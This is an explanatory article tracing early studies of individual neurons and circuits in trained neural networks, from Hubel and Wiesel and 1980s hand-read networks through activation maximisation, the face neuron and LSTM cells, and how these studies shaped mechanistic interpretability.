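# Early neuron and circuit studies of trained neural networks, and how they shaped mechanistic interpretability

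## What it means to study a neuron or a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by working out the computation inside it. A neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic units, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern them. Training can produce a network that tells a hundred breeds of dog apart, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how the network does it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

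Most mechanistic interpretability research now focuses on language models, but the field's oldest studies were done long before it had that name. In the 1980s, researchers interpreted very small networks by hand. In the 2010s, they found single units in large networks that responded to recognisable things, and in 2020 and 2021 one group traced the connections among the units of an image classifier. Barez and colleagues count much of this earlier work as part of the field's history. In nearly all of it, researchers started with one unit or a handful and tried to work out what those units were doing.

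### A neuron in numbers

A neuron, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one more fixed number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. The activation is the neuron's output.

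Suppose a neuron in an image classifier takes input from three earlier neurons, one that responds to wheels, one to car windows and one to fur. Its weights on them are 2, 1 and −3, and its bias is −1. A photograph of a car might activate the wheel neuron at 0.9, the window neuron at 0.6 and the fur neuron at 0. The total is 1.8 + 0.6 − 0 − 1 = 1.4, so the neuron is active. Windows alone give 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero. If a large dog sits in front of the car and raises the fur input to 0.8, with the other inputs unchanged, the total falls to −1.0 and the neuron again outputs zero. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, inputs with negative weights inhibit it, and the bias sets how much evidence it needs to respond.

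Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in pixels, each later layer takes in the outputs of the one before it, and the last gives a score for each category. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between layers, each score would be just a weighted sum of the pixels.

Image networks add one more idea, convolution. Instead of learning separate weights for every spot in the picture, the network learns a small grid of weights and applies the same grid at every position. Take this one, with a bias of zero:

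```
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
```

When the grid covers a patch of nine pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark, a bright vertical line down the middle column gives a total of 6. A line in either side column gives −3, and because negative totals are set to zero, the output is 0. A horizontal line also gives 0, as does a patch that is bright all over. The grid therefore detects vertical lines, and sliding it across the image produces a map of where they are.

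In a convolutional network, a channel is the map of activations produced by applying the same weights at every position. It contains one neuron per position, but researchers usually treat it as a single neuron because those neurons share their weights. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network, generated most of its images to activate whole channels.

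Connections between later layers work the same way, so the link between two channels is a grid of weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes 5×5 grids in InceptionV1, an image-classifying network also known as GoogLeNet. A positive weight at a given position in the grid means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position. One neuron the paper describes responds to cars. Its weights show that wheel neurons excite it at the bottom of its input region and car-window neurons excite it at the top. These neurons and the weights between them form a small circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation.

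### Four questions about a unit

Faced with a unit like that, the early studies asked one or more of these questions:

- What makes it respond?
- What is it built from?
- What uses it?
- Does it appear in other networks?

A researcher can find out what makes a unit respond using only inputs and activations, either by collecting the real images that activate it most or by drawing artificial images and varying them. The incoming weights show what the unit is built from, and the outgoing weights show what uses it. A curve detector, for example, might feed a circle detector. Finding out whether the same unit occurs elsewhere requires at least one more network, and it is difficult because two units in different networks can rise and fall together over thousands of photographs and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for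 dogs' bodies. They nevertheless made recurrence across networks one of the three claims on which they founded their programme.

A more familiar way to study why a network produced an output is to ask which parts of the input affected it. Methods of this kind, called attribution, typically produce a heat map over the pixels. *Feature Visualization* treats attribution as a separate line of research from its own, and the toy car neuron shows why. For the photograph with no dog in it, an attribution would correctly credit 1.8 to the wheels and 0.6 to the windows. But it would not reveal the weight of −3 on fur, because there was no fur to multiply it by. It also would not show which later neurons depend on the car neuron.

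In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) consider attribution useful for checking decisions and catching bias. Part of its appeal is that people can use it without understanding the network's internal structure, but this is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand that structure.

### What neuroscience had already tried

Neuroscientists had spent decades asking what makes a cell respond, and researchers studying artificial networks borrowed much of their method. In the classic case, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel inserted microelectrodes into the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats and shone patterns of light on a screen in front of them. Their paper *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962) reported on 303 cells.

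Each cell had a receptive field, the region of the retina (or of the visual field) where light could influence its firing. Units in image networks have receptive fields in the same sense. A first-layer unit with a 3×3 grid has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels, a unit that applies another 3×3 grid to the first layer's output has one of 5×5 pixels, and the fields keep growing in later layers.

Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field had separate regions where light excited the cell and where light inhibited it, with straight parallel boundaries between them. One common type had a narrow excitatory strip with an inhibitory flank on each side, the same layout as the grid above. A slit of light along the strip made the cell respond strongly, while light over the whole field had little or no effect. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually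 weakened the response greatly or abolished it. A plot of a cell's response against the angle of the slit is called a tuning curve, and in this case it has a narrow peak. Tuning curves can be plotted for any property an experimenter can vary smoothly, such as size or curvature.

The other 70 cells were "complex". Their responses also depended on orientation, but hardly on position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees of visual angle long. Mapping with small spots of light had worked well for simple cells, but it revealed almost nothing about what complex cells would respond to.

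Hubel and Wiesel then proposed how the visual system might build such cells. A simple cell could get its strip by adding up the outputs of cells whose small round fields lie in a row. Those cells are in the lateral geniculate body, an earlier relay station. A complex cell could add up the outputs of simple cells whose fields share an orientation but have staggered positions. In the toy network, the equivalent of a complex cell would be a second-layer neuron with a positive weight on the vertical-line channel at every position in its grid. It would respond to a vertical line anywhere in its field.

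The scheme is elegant, but they called it tentative because they had no way to check it. Ideally, they would have examined every cell that fed into a single cortical cell, but they wrote that the available techniques seemed "hopelessly inadequate" for something as complicated as the cortex. So they measured what made the cells respond and inferred which inputs produced those responses. In an artificial network, researchers can read all of a neuron's incoming weights from a file.

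One of their worries does apply to trained networks. They had to search for good stimuli for complex cells by trial and error, sometimes for hours, and they noted that they might over- or underestimate how complicated the best stimulus was. A researcher who shows a network a few thousand photographs runs the same risk, because a unit may respond best to something that none of them shows.

### One neuron or many

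In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow based a doctrine on this style of research. He proposed that a perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of highly specific neurons, out of a very large number that are mostly silent. If so, describing what single cells respond to is a good way to explain perception, and perhaps the best.

The opposing idea is that meaning lies in patterns of activity. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) set out the contrast for artificial networks. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things.

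Their best argument for distributed representation is about efficiency. Say that some units have to encode the position of a dot on a plane. The local solution is to cut the plane into small zones and give each zone a unit, but then accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. Now let the zones be large and overlapping. Every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, a unit switches on or off and the overall pattern changes, so accuracy is proportional to the number of units times the radius of the zones. Widening the zones makes each unit vaguer and the pattern as a whole more precise. The gain is larger for things with more properties: with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the encoding 32 times as accurate. The catch is that this works only when few dots are present at once, since a crowd of them switches on too many units to tell apart. (The same condition matters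 for superposition, a much later account of how a layer can store more features than it has neurons.)

A pattern can also contain information that the next unit cannot use. Hinton and colleagues show this with three-letter strings, using a separate unit for each letter in each position. The strings "wig", "leg", "weg" and "lig" all produce different patterns, but no set of weights will make a decision unit fire for the words "wig" and "leg" and not for the non-words "weg" and "lig". Together, the two words use the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so both pairs give the decision unit the same total input. If both words clear the threshold, at least one of the non-words must clear it too.

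Bereska and Gavves point out that functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which distinguishes single neurons from the other directions (weighted combinations of neurons) in a layer. This makes it reasonable to look at neurons first, but it doesn't guarantee that individual neurons will correspond to what the network represents. If the network's representations are thoroughly distributed, studying single neurons might be mostly a waste of time.

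Neuroscience itself moved partway from Barlow's emphasis on single selective cells towards population codes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They cite an experiment on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read off the details of a task from the population after leaving out the individually selective neurons. They advise treating the single neuron as a hypothesis rather than ruling it out as the thing to study, which seems right.

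### Correlation, cause and use

Someone who says that a neuron detects fur may mean that its activation tends to be high when fur is in the picture, that the fur causes the high activation, or that the rest of the network relies on the neuron for information about fur. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next, and much of the argument over early neuron studies comes from confusing them.

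Photographs that strongly activate a neuron show what correlates with its activation, which may not be what causes it. *Feature Visualization* gives an example. An image optimised to activate one unit in InceptionV1 seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the optimisation had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and showed mostly the texture of fur. One of the real photographs that activated the unit was of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Because eyes and fur appear together in most photographs of dogs, photographs alone would have left it unclear which of them the unit responded to. Optimised images help because they contain only what raised the activation. However, the Brendel Group's *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested human participants and found that the images conveyed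 less about causes than researchers had thought.

Even a neuron that responds to fur itself, rather than to something that often appears with fur, may have no effect on the network's output. Hu and colleagues describe a similar gap in human vision. Researchers can decode a seen object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise the object.

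The standard way to test whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which means removing the unit, or fixing its output at some value such as zero, and seeing what changes. In the toy example, ablating the wheel unit takes the car neuron from 1.4 to zero. Ablating the fur unit changes nothing for that photograph, but with the dog in the picture, ablating it would switch the car neuron back on. An ablation may therefore have no effect only because the experimenter tested the wrong inputs.

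Ablation can also understate or overstate what a component does. When researchers ablate attention heads, a type of component in language models, later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss, so the damage understates what the heads were doing. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch leads to the opposite error. It disrupts the bird's singing at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream. They distinguish causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role, the operation that the component performs.

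*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* makes the same distinction with a chip that engineers already understood. The experimenters removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start up several video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. A few stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits, and Donkey Kong happened to need some that the other games did not, so it would be a mistake to infer, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that the chip contained a Donkey Kong transistor. The ablation correctly showed that the game depended on the transistor, but learning that the transistor was part of an adder would have required examining its connections.

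## Small networks read by hand, 1986 to the 1990s

The earliest trained networks had so few connections that a researcher could examine all of them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented a training procedure that compares a network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The training examples specify only the inputs and outputs. Training determines what the units in between, called hidden units, respond to, so it was natural to examine those units afterwards.

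### A network that detects symmetry

One of their networks takes in a row of six inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output should be on if the row is the same in both directions. Eight of the 64 possible rows are symmetric. Simply adding up evidence from the inputs can't solve this task, because no single input is evidence for or against symmetry. The network therefore has two hidden units, A and B below. Counting biases, training had to set 17 numbers. They started out small and random, and after 1,425 passes through the 64 rows the weights from the inputs were these:

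| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Weight to B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

In each row of the table, mirrored positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign. The hidden units have negative biases, so they stay off when their inputs add up to zero. The output unit has a positive bias, so it stays on unless a hidden unit suppresses it.

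For the symmetric input 101101, unit A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. B's inputs also cancel, so both units stay off and the output stays on. Changing the last digit gives 101100, where nothing cancels the 14.2 from position 1. A receives 14.2, switches on and turns the output off, while B receives −14.2 and stays off. B is needed for inputs such as 001101, the reverse of 101100, where A receives −14.2 and B receives 14.2.

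The sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs. If all the weights were 1 on the left and −1 on the right, the asymmetric input 100010 would also give a total of zero. The trained weights avoid this because their sizes, going inwards from either end, are in the ratio 4:1:2. The eight possible left halves therefore give A eight different totals, from −3.6 to 21.4 in steps of about 3.6. The right half subtracts the total that its mirror image would give on the left. In effect, the network turns each half into a number and checks whether the two numbers are equal.

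This explains everything the network does, and a reader can check it by hand against all 64 inputs. A later replication, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained 30 networks from different random starting weights. Of the 20 that solved the task, 17 had the 1:2:4 pattern, though the largest weights were not always at the same positions. The other three used different proportions, so even a network with only 17 weights and biases can solve the task in more than one way. The replication used inputs of −1 and 1 and different training settings, so its success rate may not apply to the original set-up.

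### Hidden units for nationality and generation

The other network learned facts about two families. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, gave the fuller account of it. One family is English and the other Italian, each has twelve members, and the two family trees have exactly the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", the network should activate the output unit for the right answer. (Colin has two aunts, so in his case it should activate two.)

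The network has 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships. Each group feeds its own set of six hidden units. These twelve units feed a central layer of twelve, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. Because each person has a separate input unit, the input doesn't indicate that Colin is English or that he is young. The network can learn such things only from the facts it is trained on.

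Hinton looked at the weights from the input units for the 24 people to their six hidden units. One hidden unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. Most of the units ignored nationality, so the network represented an English person and the corresponding Italian in nearly the same way and could use much of the same computation for both families.

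None of the six units representing the person in the question encoded that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. Relationship words like "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. One of the six hidden units for relationships encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a word like "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the first person's sex too. What a hidden unit represents therefore depends on the details of the task, and someone looking for an obvious human category could easily have found nothing.

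Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to read. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent, so that weights which did little to reduce the error faded and the size of the others indicated how useful they were. He ran this modified training for 1,500 passes through the data, although the network could have reached negligible error in 573 without the shrinking.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another run from different starting weights. This is encouraging for the reading of the network, but four facts are not many. A small imperfection in the outputs may be better evidence. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, as one would expect if it handled the two families together.

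Hinton suggested explaining what it meant for a unit to encode something like "old" by listing the people for whom the unit was active. He wanted to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network understood the word. With 24 people, that list fully describes what activates the unit.

### Bar detectors that measured shading

A full description of what activates a unit can still give the wrong idea of what the unit is for. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to determine the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from the shading in images of them, meaning the gradual change from light to dark across a curved surface. The network's units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of visual cortex neurons that researchers commonly took for edge or bar detectors and had never associated with shading.

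The 3×3 grid for vertical lines from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose it covers part of a rounded pillar with a soft highlight down the middle, so that the brightness in each row is 0.5, 0.8, 0.5. Each row contributes −0.5 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The unit is active even though the picture contains no line. Whether it serves as a line detector or as a measure of curvature depends on what later units do with its output.

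Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's connections to the next stages its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field, and argued that working out a unit's function requires knowing both. Their network shows that a bar-shaped receptive field is compatible with a role in perceiving shape, which is enough to undermine the usual inference from receptive field to function. It doesn't prove that the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded from have that role.

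### Groups of units instead of single ones

Reading hidden units one at a time was already becoming difficult in networks with a few dozen of them. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. The standard version has 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a version that was 95 per cent correct on a list of 1,000 common words.

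About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few units were easy to interpret, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Removing units one at a time would probably have revealed little, because no single unit or connection was essential.

So they analyzed the hidden layer as a whole. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and computed the average activation of each of the 80 hidden units for each pairing. A clustering procedure grouped the pairings with the most similar activations, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups to form a tree. The biggest division in the tree separated all vowels from all consonants. Below that, vowels grouped mostly by letter, while consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded.

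Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this for three networks trained from different starting weights. The networks' weights were completely different, and no units with the same function could be found across networks, yet the trees were the same apart from some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the invariant properties of a network should be sought in groups of units rather than in single units or connections. That was a reasonable conclusion from three networks, but the agreement may partly reflect the output code they had chosen for all three. The code describes vowels by features such as height and consonants by features such as "stop" and "nasal", so training a network to produce it favors separating vowels from consonants.

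Clustering also doesn't show how the network gets from letters to sounds. Elman made this complaint in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), citing NETtalk as a network whose workings remained hard to explain after inspection. He thought the tempting claim that such a network had learned "implicit" rules described people's own failure to understand the mechanism.

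His own network was recurrent, meaning that its hidden activations at one step feed back in at the next and act as a memory. It took in sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with 23 vocabulary items and relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", the network has to keep track of the plural "boys" while it processes the clause about Mary.

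Elman wanted to know where in its 70 hidden units the network stored this information. He saw no reason to expect a single unit to hold it, so he used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. He then plotted the network's position along some of these directions after each word.

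Two of the test sentences were "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second component, their paths stayed apart through the relative clause and came together at the main verb, when the number of the subject stopped mattering. Components 1 and 11 showed how the network handled nested clauses. A relative clause followed much the same path as a main clause but in a shifted position, and each further level of nesting shifted it again. After about three levels the representation degraded, and agreement got worse in sentences that depended on it.

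These plots get closer to a mechanism than a clustering tree does, because they show information persisting for as long as the network needs it. But they still only record activity, and Elman found a case in which the network kept information it did not need. Its internal states distinguished the two relative clauses in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", although treating them alike would not have affected its predictions.

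### Turning a recurrent network into a finite automaton

For some recurrent networks, researchers could go further and write down the whole computation. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Elman mentions that when Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a recurrent network on strings from such a machine, the network's internal states corresponded to the machine's. The network also distinguished between different routes to the same state.

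Automaton extraction tries to recover a finite-state machine from a trained network. Barez and colleagues cite work by Giles and colleagues in 1992 and by Omlin and Giles in 1996, and see it as similar to recent work on circuits in language models. A toy example would be a recurrent network with two hidden units that reads strings of 0s and 1s and should answer "yes" if the number of 1s is even.

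1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into "low" and "high". Every internal state now falls into one of four boxes.
2. Put the network in its starting state and note the box and the network's answer.
3. Feed it a 0 and note the box it moves to. Return to the same state, feed it a 1 and do the same.
4. Repeat this from every new box until no new ones turn up.
5. Merge any boxes that give the same answers for every possible continuation of the string.

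Suppose the first four steps produce this table:

| Box | Answer | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low (start) | yes | low, low | high, low |
| high, low | no | high, low | low, high |
| low, high | yes | low, high | high, low |

The network never enters the fourth box. From either "yes" box, a 0 leaves the network where it is and a 1 sends it to the "no" box, so the two can be merged. That leaves two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 switches between them. The distinction between the two "yes" boxes recorded the route taken, much like the extra distinctions in the network that Elman mentions.

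The result is attractive because it is short and makes predictions for strings of any length, including ones much longer than those in the training data. A researcher can feed such strings to both the network and the automaton and see whether they agree. They may disagree because the boxes are an approximation, and a box that is too large can contain two internal states that lead to different answers. Smaller boxes reduce that risk but may produce an automaton with so many states that it explains very little. Dividing each of Elman's 70 units in two would give 2⁷⁰ boxes, about a thousand billion billion, although the network would visit only some of them. More fundamentally, Elman's grammar allows clauses inside clauses without end, and no finite automaton can keep track of unlimited nesting.

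### Why the method did not carry over to larger networks

The networks that researchers read most completely were easier to understand because they were small and because researchers already knew what a correct solution had to do. They could define symmetry exactly, and Hinton could draw the family trees before looking at any weights. This made it much easier to recognise a unit for "generation". Researchers could also list all the inputs. The symmetry network has 64, and the family-tree network has 24 × 12 = 288 combinations of person and relationship, many of which have no answer.

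NETtalk was already too complex to explain this way. Its input layer allows about 17 billion combinations of seven characters, so nobody could check an explanation against all of them. English pronunciation has no short, exact rule to compare the network with. Most hidden units did several things at once, and the network had over a thousand times as many weights as the symmetry network. Later image classifiers were harder to explain on every count, since nobody can write a rule for recognising a dog in a photograph or list all possible photographs.

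Studying groups of units was a sensible response, but it gave a less complete explanation than the analysis of the symmetry network had. A clustering tree or a plot of principal components shows how a layer organises information, but not the calculation that produces the output. Elman noted that researchers tended to assume distributed representations could not be analysed. He disagreed and called for new techniques. When researchers later read an algorithm for modular addition from the weights of a trained network, they again chose a small network, an exactly defined task and inputs they could list.

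## Interpretable neurons in deep networks, 2009 to 2017

In image networks too large to read by hand, researchers could collect the photographs that activated a neuron most. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) noted that someone then has to decide how many photographs to look at and guess what they have in common, and that it is hard to tell which part of each photograph mattered. They proposed computing an image that would activate the neuron most.

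### Computing an image that activates a neuron

Their method, activation maximisation, is close to training turned around. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error, whereas activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
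3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) stays fixed.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Without step 4, the procedure could raise the activation simply by making the pixel values larger and larger.

For a first-layer neuron, the best image is known in advance to be proportional to the neuron's weights. The 3×3 grid for vertical lines, for example, has weights of −1, 2, −1 in each row. Three bright pixels down the middle give a total of 6. An image with the same norm, but with 0.82 in the middle column and −0.41 on either side, gives about 7.35. If 0 is black, the negative values are darker than any real pixel. Erhan and colleagues allowed such impossible values because keeping the pixels within the normal range gave worse results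 on handwritten digits.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12×12 patches of natural images, with nine random starting images per neuron. Most of the nine converged to roughly the same picture. This was surprising because the activation of a third-layer neuron is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have had many separate peaks. Some third-layer pictures looked like pseudo-digits, and each picture mostly activated the neuron it was made for. But on 20×20 patches, the procedure no longer converged to one picture. They suspected that it had worked before only because the images were simple.

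In a network that takes full-sized photographs, such as InceptionV1, the plain procedure produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the neuron strongly but look like nothing in a real photograph. According to *Feature Visualization*, much of the research after 2009 went into regularisation, which adds constraints to keep the image natural. Some methods blur the image at every step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers to get more recognisable pictures.

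*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016) used a second network, trained to generate images, to keep the results realistic. The pictures look almost real, but it is unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. For example, a generator that has learned that fur and eyes usually appear together may add eyes to a picture for a neuron that responds only to fur.

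*Feature Visualization* used the lighter constraints, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. It also addressed a different weakness, which is that one optimised image shows only one of the things a neuron may respond to. The remedy was to optimise several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each image, the method makes a table G of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places:

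G(i, j) = sum over positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity of these tables, summed over all pairs of images. Suppose a layer has only two channels, for fur and eyes, and two positions. An image with fur at both positions and an eye at one has table entries 2, 1, 1, 1. An image with fur at both and no eyes has 2, 0, 0, 0. Their cosine similarity is 4 / (√7 × 2), or about 0.76, compared with 1 for two identical images. Dropping the eyes from one of two identical images therefore raises the objective, provided that the neuron stays active without them. Moving the same fur to another position does not raise it, because the table sums over positions.

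Pushing the generated images to differ from one another produced several kinds of ball for one neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1. For another neuron, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which no single idea seems to cover. This pressure can also put irrelevant things into the images, so checking them against real photographs is still worthwhile.

### Faces, textures and objects in image networks

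A neuron that detected faces was probably the most striking find of the period. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could develop a face detector without labels marking which images contained faces. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights to reconstruct the frames from its activations. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces, trying 20 activation thresholds per neuron and keeping the best.

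The best neuron classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "no face" every time. Choosing the neuron and threshold on the test images inflates its measured accuracy, but the baselines had a similar advantage. The best of 100,000 simple filters, chosen on the same images, reached 74 per cent, and the best neuron in the same network before training reached 67 per cent.

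Le and colleagues also retrained the network after removing every training frame in which a standard program detected a face. The best neuron then reached only 72.5 per cent, which is good evidence that the original neuron became selective for faces because the videos contained them. Activation maximisation on the face neuron produced a recognisable face. The best neurons for human bodies and cat faces reached about 77 and 75 per cent.

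Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked at every layer of a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. To see what in a photograph had activated a channel, they set all the other activations in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and loses its position, so they recorded these positions when running the network forwards and used them when running it backwards. The result looks like a piece of the photograph, with the parts that most activated the channel emphasised.

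They showed the nine strongest activations for each channel in a random selection. The layers went roughly as follows:

| Layer | What channels responded to |
|---|---|
| 2 | corners, and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | textures such as mesh, and text |
| 4 | more specific things, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

In one case the nine photograph patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass behind the objects. To check that the reconstructions were accurate, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph. The channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the part shown in the reconstruction.

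The same test showed that the feature with the strongest response was not always the one that most affected the network's answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in layer 5 responded to the lettering on the car, but covering the wheel changed the answer most. Reconstructions also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. After the reconstructions showed gaps and artefacts in its first two layers, they made the first-layer filters smaller and spaced them more closely. The share of images whose correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent.

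ImageNet's labels name objects, so it isn't very surprising that a network trained on them detects objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used a network with the same design trained on 2.4 million images to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels used to train this network named only the scenes, not the objects in them.

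They first measured which part of an image each neuron responded to by covering small squares of the images that activated it most, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recording how the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, a neuron could in principle receive input from a region 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its activation averaged about 72 pixels. They then cut each neuron's top 60 images down to the active regions and showed them to paid online workers, who named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit and classed the theme as anything from a simple colour to a whole scene. Around 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of their images.

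Of the 256 neurons in that last stage, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp neuron preferring a particular type of lamp. The number of neurons for an object correlated moderately with how often it appeared in scenes (0.54) and much more strongly with how useful it was for telling scenes apart (0.84). As in Hinton's family-tree network, the task shaped what the hidden units represented. However, the workers who labeled each neuron saw only images that activated it strongly, so a neuron with a high score may also have responded moderately to many other things.

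### Cells that track quotes, line length and sentiment

Recurrent networks trained on text produced similar discoveries. Many used a design named long short-term memory (LSTM), in which each memory cell stores a number and updates it at every character:

new value = f × old value + i × g

Here g is the candidate value to add to the cell, and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value.

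Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code. They coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell switched on inside quotation marks. Others switched on inside comments in the code or inside the brackets after an "if", and one rose with the depth of indentation. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell gradually until the next line break. A cell could do this by keeping its forget gate, f, at 0.98, for instance. A starting value of 1 would then fall to about 0.24 after 70 characters, roughly the length of a line in the novel's file.

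The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could directly detect dependencies of at most 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues guessed that such cells form on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible, because a cell that holds its value for 50 steps may well hold it for 200.

They also compared the network with a statistical model that saw only the previous 20 characters. The network was much better at predicting line breaks and closing brackets, which is where cells like these should help. But they did not switch the cells off, so the comparison doesn't show how much these cells contributed to the advantage. They also didn't say how many cells they could interpret. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) argued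 that inspecting cells in this way rarely supports definite or quantitative conclusions, and that it becomes less useful as networks grow.

The sentiment neuron partly answered that objection. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, which for plain English is the next character. They then fitted a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and found that the classifier relied mostly on one unit.

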